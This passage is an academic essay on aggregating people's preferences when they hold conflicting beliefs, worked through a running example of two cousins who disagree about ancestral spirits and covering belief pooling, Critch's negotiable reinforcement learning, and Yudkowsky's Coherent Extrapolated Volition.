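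*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) requires $p_0$ to match every probability on which people agree. If both cousins assign probability 0.01 to the undemanding spirits, $p_0$ must do so too. The rite's expected total is then $0.99 \times (-4) + 0.01 \times 2 = -3.94$, so at least one cousin loses and the rite fails again. But if Ada says 0.01 and Ben says 0.02, the restriction no longer applies and the rite passes.

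Both tests also favour whatever the family already does. If the rite is an annual custom, a proposal to drop it can't pass, because both cousins would vote against it.

### Every credence in dispute

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what was inside a pillow. Joe thought the probability that it was natural down was 0.9, and Bob thought it was 0.1. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow, since they had to cut it open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain $0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 100 = 35$ dollars, although together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the replacement.

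Their belief-neutral criterion ranks one option below another if its total expected utility is lower under every weighted average of people's credences, and above it if the total is higher under every one. Otherwise, the criterion doesn't rank the two. The rite's total is −4 at every credence from 0.1 to 0.9, so a family that weights the cousins equally should reject it, even if it is an old custom.

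If the credence in spirits is $p$, the dinner's expected total is $5p - 1$. This is 3.5 by Ada's credence and −0.5 by Ben's, so the criterion leaves the dinner unranked, although both cousins want it. The total is negative by Ben's credence only because that credence gives Ada an expected loss of 1.5. The criterion counts this loss even though she doesn't expect it and Ben would let her risk it.

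A second version of the criterion needs no weights for the cousins' utilities if they can compensate each other. By Ada's credence, she gains 0.4 from the rite and Ben loses 4.4. Both would do better if they skipped the rite and Ben gave Ada something worth more than 0.4 to her and less than 4.4 to him. By Ben's credence, both would do better if they skipped it and Ada compensated Ben. At a credence of 0.5, both lose from the rite, so they can skip it without compensation. Whatever the credence, some alternative is better for both, so the rite is inefficient.

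Brunnermeier and colleagues assume the planner is sure somebody's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they set aside disagreements that come from different prior beliefs. This assumption seems reasonable in the pillow example. But Ada and Ben may have reasoned equally well from different starting points, in which case the planner has no error to correct. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on the criterion by characterising how a planner chooses among people's beliefs when she fears they are misspecified.

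Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people whose credences cover a range. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, consider a principle that mirrors the one from 2004 and counts unanimity only when everyone values the relevant outcomes alike, whatever they believe. The group's range of credences can then be any part of the span its members' credences cover. A family that used the whole span from 0.1 to 0.9 and weighted the cousins equally would reject the rite and withhold judgement on the dinner.

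### Weighing values and leaving the credence open

Ada and Ben may expect different weather tomorrow, but if the noon temperature were measured to a millionth of a degree, both would put the probability that the last digit is even very close to one half. The finer the measurement, the more closely they would agree. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, by Marcus Pivato and Élise Flore Tchouante, applies the Pareto principle only to preferences about options that depend on such events, in the limit as the measurement becomes finer. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but its credences can be anything.

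Pivato and Tchouante regard this freedom as an advantage. They see what a group should believe as an epistemic question and how it should weigh people's welfare as an ethical one, so they see no reason for the same theorem to answer both. With equal weights, the family can reject the rite without deciding how likely spirits are. For the dinner, it has to decide only whether that probability is above 0.2. The cousins then have a much smaller disagreement, though they still need a way to settle it.

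### Geometric pooling

Linear pooling conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose Ada and her sister Dora disagree about whether a local medium can hear the dead. Ada gives this a probability of 0.9 and Dora gives it 0.5. The medium then gets their grandmother's nickname wrong, which the sisters agree is nine times as likely if she can't hear the dead. By Bayes' rule, each sister should divide her odds by nine, so Ada's fall from 9 to 1 and Dora's fall from 1 to 1/9.

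| | Ada | Dora | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| After it, if the sisters update and then pool | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After it, if they pool and then update | – | – | 0.21 | 0.25 |

If the sisters use linear pooling, the difference between 0.30 and 0.21 could cost them money. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the medium can hear the dead. Before she answers, they value the ticket at 21, assuming she will get the nickname wrong. They would therefore sell one for 25, with the sale cancelled if she answers correctly. If she gets the nickname wrong, they update separately, pool again and value the same ticket at 30, so they would buy it back for 29. They would then have lost 4 whether or not she can hear the dead.

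Geometric pooling avoids this. The group multiplies its members' credences in each state, with belief weights as exponents, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(s) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(s)^{v_i}}{\sum_{t}\prod_i p_i(t)^{v_i}}, \qquad \sum_i v_i = 1$$

With two people, two states and equal weights, the group's odds are the square root of the product of the two people's odds. For Ada and Dora this is $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$, a credence of 0.75. The result is 1/3 whether we divide the group's odds by nine after pooling or divide each sister's odds by nine before pooling.

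Dietrich proves that a group that meets three conditions must combine utilities linearly and credences geometrically. The group must update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same thing. Its preferences must change continuously with its members' preferences. It must also be indifferent whenever all its members are, provided they have the same credences about everything. This last condition is weaker than the one from 2004, and it doesn't apply to people who agree on a probability for conflicting reasons.

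The theorem does not hold when there are exactly two states, because learning which one is true then removes all uncertainty. In the medium's case, the sisters can make the theorem apply by including the medium's answer in the description of each state, which gives four states.

For Ada and Ben, geometric pooling with equal weights gives a credence of 0.5, the same as linear pooling, and the family again rejects the rite. But the figure changes if the cousins describe the possibilities in more detail. Suppose they distinguish kind spirits from stern ones. Ada splits her 0.9 into 0.81 for kind and 0.09 for stern, and Ben splits his 0.1 into 0.01 and 0.09. The square roots of the products are 0.09 for kind spirits, 0.09 for stern spirits and 0.3 for none. After rescaling, the family's credence in spirits is 0.375, even though neither cousin has become less confident that spirits exist. Linear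 pooling would still give 0.5.

Dietrich replies that an ideally rational agent would use the most detailed states possible. He adds that linear pooling isn't stable in practice either, because people who become aware of finer distinctions tend to revise their old credences. Both points seem right, but nobody has a complete list of the kinds of spirit there might be. Until someone does, the credence the family gets from geometric pooling depends on how finely the cousins happen to distinguish those kinds.

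Geometric pooling can even change a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose two aunts both have credence 0.5 in spirits, but one splits this into 0.4 for kind spirits and 0.1 for stern ones, and the other does the reverse. Their pooled credence in spirits is about 0.44, while the 2004 condition requires 0.5. Dietrich conjectures that only a rule that copies one person's credences can satisfy both that condition and his own.

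Geometric pooling also gives a veto to any member who is certain. If Ben gave spirits a credence of zero, the geometric pool would be zero however confident Ada was, whereas the linear pool would be 0.45.

### What would a credence of 0.5 in spirits mean?

Neither cousin thinks that spirits are as likely as not. An outsider could defend 0.5 as a judgement if the cousins had started out undecided and then found separate evidence of equal strength, one for spirits and one against. But pooling is not a method for combining separate evidence. If two people who started out undecided had each reached 0.9 on independent evidence, someone who knew all of it should give odds of 81 to 1, or a credence of about 0.99. Linear and geometric pooling both leave the pair at 0.9. Dietrich mentions that geometric weights could sum to more than 1, which would allow the higher credence, but the group would then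 override credences that all its members share.

If Ada and Ben differ only in their starting points, 0.5 has no more evidence behind it than 0.4 or 0.6. It can still be a fair compromise because neither cousin gets their way, but its fairness isn't evidence of how likely spirits are.

Even the credences in the average are hard to establish. Ada's choice about the rite depends only on two products, $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and $0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$. A credence of 0.5, with utilities of 1.8 and −1, would give the same products and the same vote. If Ada had that credence and those utilities, and Ben had the same ones with the states reversed, the rite would be worth 0.8 in total whether or not spirits exist, and the family should hold it. As Dietrich notes, choices no longer determine beliefs once utilities can vary with the state. Bets on whether spirits exist might separate Ada's credence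 from her utilities if the prize were worth the same to her in either case, but nobody could tell who had won, so the family has to rely on what the cousins say they believe.

Someone also has to set the weights. If the cousins' utilities count equally, the family should hold the dinner when its credence in spirits is above 0.2. With a belief weight of 0.15 for Ada, linear pooling gives a credence of 0.22, so the family should hold the dinner, but geometric pooling gives 0.18, so it shouldn't. None of the theorems determines the belief weights. For the roof, the family could check how often Ben has been right about roofs, but neither cousin has a track record on spirits.

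Equal weights avoid that question, but the family must still decide whom to include. Suppose they include seven more relatives who share Ben's credence and don't care whether the dinner happens. The average of the nine credences is then 0.19, so the family cancels a dinner that the only two people who care about it want.

Ada may also ask why only the living count. If spirits exist, the ancestors have preferences too. Suppose the rite would be worth 10 to them. Its total is then +6 if spirits exist and still −4 if they don't, so at a credence of 0.5 the family should hold it. Ben could accept this calculation, since the ancestors count only in the state where they exist. But he might object that the figure of 10 is Ada's estimate and that nobody can check it with the ancestors.

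## Should influence shift towards the party whose beliefs predict better?

An obvious way to set the cousins' belief weights is to give more to whoever has predicted better, and a theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) seems to support this. Critch considers two parties, such as nations that might otherwise race to build competing machines, who build one machine to act for them both over a long period. Suppose they choose instructions that they could not change to the benefit of both, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proves that the machine must then increasingly favour the wishes of whichever party better predicts what the machine observes.

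### Where the shifting weights come from

Suppose Ada and Ben leave the family's money with a trustee, who will follow written instructions for many years. The instructions form a policy, which specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal here if no other policy is better for both cousins, each judging by their own credences.

The trustee may also toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. The pairs of expected utilities that the cousins can reach therefore form a convex region, which means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this region, where one can always draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives two weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, neither of them negative, such that the policy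 maximises

$$w_A\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,E_B[U_B]$$

Now divide each expectation according to what the trustee might have observed by some later date. If $P_A(h)$ is the probability that Ada gave at the start to the observations $h$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_h \Bigl( w_A\,P_A(h)\,E_A[U_A \mid h] + w_B\,P_B(h)\,E_B[U_B \mid h] \Bigr)$$

The trustee can act differently after each $h$, so a policy that maximises the whole sum must make the best choice for each term separately. After observing $h$, the trustee therefore treats Ada's weight as $w_A P_A(h)$ and Ben's as $w_B P_B(h)$. Rescaled so that the two add up to 1, Ada's weight is

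$$w_A(h) = \frac{w_A\,P_A(h)}{w_A\,P_A(h) + w_B\,P_B(h)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with weights in place of credences. (If the trustee's actions affect what there is to observe, $P_A(h)$ is the probability of $h$ given those actions.)

For example, Ada gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that the family house needs a new roof, and Ben gives it 0.9. They start with equal weights, and an inspection finds that the roof needs replacing. Ada's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and Ben's becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, which rescale to 0.1 and 0.9.

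The trustee then has enough money left for either a shrine, worth 3 to Ada by her own credences, or a garden, worth 2 to Ben. Neither cousin cares about the other's project. With equal weights the trustee would have built the shrine, but the garden now has the higher weighted value, 1.8 to 0.3.

Both cousins would have agreed beforehand to let the roof decide, odd as that seems. Ada expected to get her shrine with probability 0.9, which was worth 2.7 to her, and Ben's prospect of a garden was worth 1.8 to him. A coin toss between the two projects would have been worth only 1.5 to Ada and 1 to Ben. In effect, they bet on the roof, with influence over the trustee as the stake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Nobody's plans depend on his birth year, but whoever holds the money has to find it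 out to settle the bet.

The result is compatible with Mongin's impossibility theorem, which concerns a group with a single set of credences and a single utility function. The trustee instead evaluates Ada's utility with Ada's credences and Ben's with Ben's. Critch shows that this is equivalent to being unsure whether the world works as Ada believes, in which case only her utility counts, or as Ben believes, in which case only his does. The value of an outcome then depends on the state, which Mongin's theorem does not allow. Critch requires the parties to share a list of actions and observations, but each can have its own list of states. Ada's world and Ben's can therefore contain different things, and hers may include the moods of her ancestors.

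Critch calls the choice between the two worlds a fiction, and notes that many people would think it a mistake to mix facts with values in this way. He also suggests that, to someone who reasoned like this, a shift of weight might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

### A cake and a frozen lake

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, which is more than the 20 they would get by sharing it equally. A robot with fixed weights could not follow this policy. It would ignore the colour, giving the cake to Alice if her weight was above 2/3,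 to Bob if her weight was below 1/3, and otherwise cutting it in half.

The shift in weights does not always change what the robot does. If half a cake were worth 28, the robot would cut the cake in half even after Alice's weight had risen to 0.9, and both parties would prefer that to the bet.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the rule in a simulation of a frozen lake, where an agent moves across a grid towards one of two goals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 0.2 chance of taking it to an unintended square.

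In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. Principal 1 had thought slips impossible, while Principal 2 had given eight straight successes a probability of $0.8^8$, or about 0.17, so the odds had moved about sixfold in Principal 1's favour. In a world with slips, the first move slipped, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero permanently.

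These runs illustrate the theorem in a very simple setting, but they can't show how people would react to losing influence. The losing side may be tempted to stop cooperating, so Desai and colleagues calculated how it would see its prospects, using 100 simulated continuations from each point in a run. Principal 2's expected reward fell sharply when the agent turned, and Principal 1's collapsed after the slip.

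Economists had found a similar pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine who keeps a share of consumption in the long run and who ends up with almost nothing. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture on their work, derives the same formula for the weights and simulates it for two traders who start with equal weights and never revise their beliefs. After 100 periods, the trader with the correct beliefs had practically everything. In another simulation, a fair coin decided which trader's distribution each period's outcome came from, so both traders were wrong. The one who was less wrong ended with an average share of 93%.

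### Spirits that answer prayers, and spirits that leave no trace

Suppose that spirits, if they exist, help sick relatives when the family prays for them. The cousins agree that a relative the family prays for would recover with probability 0.8 if spirits exist and 0.5 if they don't. Ada's credence in spirits is 0.9, so she gives recovery a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.77$, while Ben gives it 0.53. The table shows how their weights would change.

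| What the trustee has observed | Ada's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One relative, who recovers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| One relative, who does not recover | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Twenty relatives, of whom 16 recover | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Twenty relatives, of whom 10 recover | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Ada's weight will not settle below 0.1, however many prayers fail. She gave credence 0.1 to a world without such spirits, so she learns from the evidence until she and Ben make the same predictions and the weights stop changing. In general, when the evidence settles a question, each party's starting weight is in effect multiplied by the credence that party first gave to the truth. If a cousin started with the same weight as Ben but was certain that the prayers would work, the cousin's weight would fall to about 0.01 after ten recoveries in twenty.

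Suppose that the spirits are aware of the family but never affect anything the trustee can observe. If the cousins agree about everything else, they give every series of observations the same probability. The ratio $P_A(h)/P_B(h)$ is then always 1, so the weights stay at 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't help set the weights in the cases where the cousins most need help.

Each cousin expects to gain 0.4 from the rite, so the trustee's sum is 0.4 whatever the weights. A trustee following a Pareto-optimal policy therefore holds the rite, although its total value is negative either way.

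The cousins would also like to make a contract that depends on whether spirits exist. Ada would get a cake like Alice and Bob's if they do, and Ben would get it if they don't. Each cousin would expect 27 from this contract. But the trustee could never carry it out, because it can't observe anything that shows whether spirits exist. Every policy it can follow does the same thing whether or not spirits exist, and no such policy gives both cousins more than the 20 they get by sharing.

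The parties could agree to settle the bet by a substitute, such as a medium's verdict. They would then have something to bet on only if they disagreed about how likely the medium was to say yes, and the bet would reward whoever was better at predicting mediums.

Many views mix beliefs that can be tested with beliefs that can't. Ada may believe that her ancestors answer prayers and also that they want to be remembered. Failed prayers count against only the first belief, yet they reduce her influence over everything, including the rites of remembrance. Because her weight depends on all her predictions, accurate predictions about a roof would likewise give her more influence over questions about the dead.

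### What the loser can complain of

In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch says he expects many bad outcomes from the rule, and he does not recommend it as a standard of what is right. A party with inaccurate beliefs loses a small bet at every step, so its influence keeps falling. He thinks the most likely harm is that people will agree to an arrangement that looks excellent by their own beliefs, without realising what they have staked, and that some of them will lose badly.

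The case for accepting the rule is that it helps people agree to cooperate when each has an alternative. If Alice and Bob could each get 25 by acting alone, they would turn down an offer to share the cake but accept the bet. A party that later loses still got what it asked for, at odds it thought favourable.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the losers keep cooperating. Critch and Russell note that such a contract may help negotiations only if the parties still uphold it after its bets are settled, and their model leaves out any control the parties keep over the machine. One NIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fairer outcome.

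A minimum weight would protect the party whose beliefs predict worse, but both parties would expect less from the agreement. If neither Alice's weight nor Bob's could fall below 0.35, the robot would always cut the cake in half, and each of them would expect 20 instead of 27. Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and has no formula for the right balance.

The parties may also gain by hiding what they believe. In the cake example, if Alice pretends to think red and green equally likely, the robot still gives her the whole cake when it sees red. When it sees green, her weight falls only to 0.36, so the robot cuts the cake in half. By her real credences she now expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29$, while Bob expects only 18. This is a counterexample to another referee's view that the rule discourages hiding beliefs because it rewards accurate models. Critch lists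 honest reporting among the problems he has not solved.

### Those who never made the bet

Suppose Ada's prayers fail and her weight falls to 0.1. Sixty years later, her granddaughter, who has never believed that prayers cure anyone, wants the family to go on remembering its dead. The trustee still gives her wishes Ada's weight of 0.1. Critch has a similar worry on a larger scale. He hopes we will not lock the whole future into an arrangement that leaves huge numbers of people, or entire systems of values, without a say in what AI does.

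Children already inherit the results of their parents' good and bad investments. This seems a fair defence of inherited weights when the stakes are money, but it is less convincing for a say in how the family lives, because Ada's mistake about medicine is no evidence that remembering the dead matters less. The family could reset the weights in each generation, but Ada and Ben would then have less to bet with, and each would expect less from the agreement at the start.

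### Is the agreement worth respecting?

The bet on the cake is also a case of spurious unanimity. Sharing gives Alice and Bob a total of 40, while the bet gives them a total of 30 whichever colour the robot sees. If they had the same credence in red, and it was between 1/3 and 2/3, both would prefer to share the cake.

Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, object to using Pareto optimality as a standard when people judge by conflicting beliefs. In their model, an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by the traders' own differing beliefs is never Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are, unless it leaves someone with nothing. They argue that even if tastes are beyond dispute, beliefs are not, because people who are wrong would regret their choices if they knew the truth. They therefore explore restrictions on trade, such as borrowing limits,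 though they admit that a market's designers have no special knowledge of the truth either.

Critch's theorem still describes what people would sign if they all judged by their own beliefs, but this objection weakens it as advice to anyone who cares how the parties actually fare. The cousins could limit their bets by telling the trustee to keep the weights fixed whatever it observes. The trustee would then ignore the roof when choosing between the shrine and the garden. It would still hold the rite every year, because no observation will test the beliefs behind that agreement.

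## Should mistaken metaphysical beliefs be corrected before preferences are counted?

The trustee goes on holding the rite because its instructions accept the cousins' beliefs as they are. People who want to help someone often don't accept that person's beliefs this way. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a very thirsty woman who tells a man she would like to drink the water in his glass, not knowing that it is poisoned. Most people would say that he should not let her have it, because she would stop wanting it if she knew.

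Her stated preference is to drink the water, but her idealised preference, the one she would have after correcting her errors or reflecting further, is not to drink it. A family that counted idealised preferences would have to correct whichever cousin is wrong about spirits before adding up their preferences. Once the cousins shared a corrected credence, Mongin's impossibility theorem would no longer apply, and the family could add up their utilities as Harsanyi proposed.

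### How far correction can go

Harsanyi came to exclude preferences that rest on mistakes. In 1977 he argued that a group should count the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton used a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water, so on Railton's account water is what is good for him.

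Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a much more ambitious correction as the goal of a future superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agree, and one of its main tasks would be to decide what should replace it. He thought programmers should not write their own moral principles into the AI, because those principles might be wrong.

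These conditions cover much more than facts like the poison. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man and says he is doing it because the man hurts others. In fact, Fred hates him, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred wants.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is closer to the glass of water. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why giving Fred box A would not help him: he will be disappointed when he opens it, he will later wish he had chosen differently, and what he wanted all along was the box with the diamond in it. Only the last reason applies to Ada. She wants to please her ancestors, and the rite can't do that if they don't exist. But she will never find out whether they exist, so she will never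 be disappointed or wish she had spent the day on something else.

### Ada without her ancestors

When the thirsty woman learns about the poison, only her belief about the glass changes; she still wants a safe drink. Correcting Ada would be harder if she explained nearly everything she valued as a way of making her ancestors happy, because the correction would also remove her reason for valuing those things.

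Suppose the family can afford to repair the ancestral tomb, hold a reunion, or pay for the children's music lessons. These are worth 6, 3 and 1 to Ada, and 0, 2 and 3 to Ben. The tomb and the reunion matter to Ada because she thinks the ancestors want them, while she likes music for its own sake. With equal weights, the family repairs the tomb. Now suppose Ada comes to agree with Ben that there are no spirits. She might respond in at least four ways.

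| Ada's response | Tomb | Reunion | Lessons | The family chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives up whatever depended on the ancestors | 0 | 0 | 1 | Lessons (total 4) |
| She values the same things without that reason | 6 | 3 | 1 | Tomb (total 6) |
| She now wants to live as they would have wished | 2 | 5 | 1 | Reunion (total 7) |
| She drops only what the belief had distorted | 0 | 3 | 1 | Reunion (total 5) |

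In the third row, Ada reads "making the ancestors happy" more abstractly. The ancestors cared most about keeping the family together, so the reunion gains value and the tomb loses some. In the fourth row, she realises that she always enjoyed seeing her relatives but cared about the tomb only because she feared angry spirits.

All four versions of Ada have the same beliefs about spirits, so correcting her belief does not determine what the family should do. The family also needs to know how she would respond to the correction, and, as with Clara and her father, there may be no fact about which response is right. The family could average over the four responses, weighting each by its probability. If they are equally likely, the reunion has the highest total, at 4.75, against 4 for the lessons. If Ada has an even chance of giving up the values that depended on the ancestors, and the other three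 responses are equally likely, the reunion falls to about 3.83 and the lessons have the highest total. Someone has to estimate those probabilities, and even Ada may not know them, because she hasn't lost her faith yet.

Yudkowsky would treat this uncertainty as a reason for restraint. He calls the unpredictability of a person's idealised wishes "spread", and thinks an AI should leave options open where spread is large. That works if the decision can wait, but if the tomb will collapse this winter, doing nothing also decides what happens to it.

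### The person doing the correcting

The man with the glass knows about the poison, but nobody in the family knows in the same way whether spirits exist. An ideal Ada who had all the facts would know, but the relatives trying to work out what she would want do not, so they would have to use their own credences. If those are close to Ben's, they will call Ada's belief an error, and if they are close to hers, they will correct Ben. Their credences therefore decide whether they hold the dinner with the prayer, which has a positive total value by Ada's credence and a negative one by Ben's. The family would then add up the cousins' utilities correctly, but with one cousin's beliefs imposed on both.

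The rite may not escape this problem, even though its total is −4 whichever cousin is right. The −5 that Ada assigns to a rite without spirits is her estimate as a believer. If she lost her belief and came to enjoy the rite as a party, as Ben does, the total in a world without spirits would be +2.

Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". This rule allows correcting the thirsty woman's wish, since she would thank anyone who told her about the poison, but not Ada's, since she has heard Ben's arguments and still disagrees. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he thinks a very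 powerful AI needs different precautions. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it because he insisted would be little better than a murderer.

Someone who honestly tries to correct other people's beliefs can still drift towards his own opinions. Oesterheld points out that people know the arguments for their own position best and find them the most convincing. He is tempted to think that committed environmentalists would support intervening in nature, or even destroying habitats, if they thought properly about how much wild animals suffer. But an environmentalist could say that Oesterheld would love nature if he had spent more time contemplating it, and might then spread wilderness to other planets on his behalf. He would not want anyone to idealise his values like that. He compares this reasoning to that of a mother who thinks everyone would put her son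 first if they knew him as well as she does.

Yudkowsky tries to guard against this by asking what he would advise programmers whose faith he rejects, such as members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side can usefully tell the other to adopt its values. He thinks each would advise the other to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity and not to fix the result in advance.

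This is a good argument for a procedure that doesn't mention any particular faith. But in Yudkowsky's story, the terrorists accept the procedure partly because they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam after enough reflection, while Yudkowsky suspects the result might be universal atheism. If each side agrees because it expects to win, the agreement has the same weakness as the cousins' votes for the rite. The agreement is stronger if, as Yudkowsky supposes, each side also doubts its own wisdom.

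### The order of the arguments

The water is poisonous no matter when the woman learns about it. But the order in which a person hears moral arguments may affect what she concludes, as it could for Clara. Oesterheld worries that a person may settle on a position early and resist later arguments, so that her values have no unique idealisation. As evidence, he cites an experiment on professional philosophers.

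Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway railway car by switching it to a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing someone in front of it. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected whether philosophers afterwards endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. About 62% of philosophers endorsed this doctrine after one order and 46% after the other.

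They repeated the test in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. 24% of participants rated switching and pushing as morally equal when they saw switching first, and 45% when they saw pushing first. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to think of arguments on both sides. They took about twice as long, but the order affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very cases, or a stable opinion about them, were no less affected by the order. This time, however, the order had no detectable effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% did in one order and 62% in the other).

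Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five other kinds of framing. Framing affected both groups overall, and the effect was smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one scenario, participants judged whether a man should divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, while the philosophers' answers showed no significant effect.

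These studies give good reason to doubt that years of reflection make a person's judgements independent of how she encounters the cases. They are weaker evidence on whether people get stuck in a position. The participants answered within minutes, whereas an idealised Ada would go on hearing arguments for years. The effect on views about double effect, which was the closest thing to settling on a position, also did not appear the second time.

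It is also unclear what would be left without such influences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 79% of philosophers chose a risky rescue plan over a safe one when a disaster was described in terms of deaths, but 32% did when it was described in terms of lives saved. Either figure, or neither, might reflect what the philosophers really prefer. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, argues that the concepts of "true preference" and "bias", which behavioural economists use when they correct people's choices, have no empirical grounding. His criticism is harder to apply to the poisoned water, where the woman would say at once that she had made a mistake.

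An AI with enough computing power could try the arguments in every order and see whether the answer changed. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. If nearly all of them led Ada to the same view, it would be reasonable to call that view hers. Otherwise, the result would again be spread across different views. Yudkowsky thinks that the AI should not guess in that case, which would avoid an arbitrary answer but leave the family without one.

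### A stranger with Ada's name

Even if the correction works and every order of arguments leads to the same fully informed Ada, she may be too unlike the actual Ada to speak for her. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to succeed in hunting and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a simulated grid of cells will eventually go blank. If enough learning would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, it is not obvious why the hunter-gatherer should care what that person wants.

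Two philosophers developed this worry into objections to full-information accounts like Railton's. David Sobel argued in 1994 that knowing all about a life includes knowing what it is like to live it, and that one mind can't hold that knowledge for every life. Someone who remembers many ways of living can't know from the inside what it is like to have known only one. So an idealised Ada who had lived as an unbeliever couldn't fully know what it is like to tend the tomb without ever having doubted that her grandmother was watching.

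Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may have no reason to accept the verdict of her fully informed self, because acquiring the information could change her personality and concerns. Railton's account partly allows for this, since it asks what the informed self would want for the actual person. In Railton's example, the informed Lonnie needn't want water for himself. But he must still care about the actual Lonnie in a way that Lonnie would recognise, and being better informed doesn't guarantee that he will. An informed Ada might pity the actual Ada's devotion or find it boring.

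Yudkowsky tries to limit the authority of distant selves. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an idealised wish to the person as she is now. He thinks distance should weaken a self's power to make things happen much more than its power to prevent them. If our distant selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, we have a reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes, but no reason to fill our lives with them. By the same reasoning, Ada's distant self could stop the family from demolishing the tomb but could not make them pay for the repairs. While still writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that rules like this might not belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make later improvements too difficult.

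### Letting people decide how to be corrected

Oesterheld argues that people also have preferences about how their values are idealised, and that these should govern how others correct them. Almost everyone would accept a warning about poison, but almost nobody would agree to read a scripture that brainwashes its readers. Many would accept new facts but not a series of arguments chosen to lead them to one conclusion. His paper concerns agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but may reason alike, and who therefore benefit from adopting a compromise between their values. He argues that if we correct others only as they would wish, we can expect them to treat our values the same way.

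He admits that this solves the problem only in theory, because it seems very difficult to find out which corrections such agents would accept. The family has an easier task, since Ben can ask Ada. But her answer may depend on the belief in dispute. She might say that nobody should revise her values without the ancestors' blessing. Ben can't obtain that blessing, and if he ignores the condition because he thinks there are no ancestors to consult, he corrects her without her permission.

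He might instead ask what conditions she would set if she knew more. Yudkowsky includes this step and notes that it has to start from the person as she is. One can ask what Ada would count as wisdom if she knew more facts, then what that wiser Ada would count as wisdom, and so on. Each round takes her further from the Ada who set the first condition, and even the first round requires someone to decide which facts about spirits to give her.

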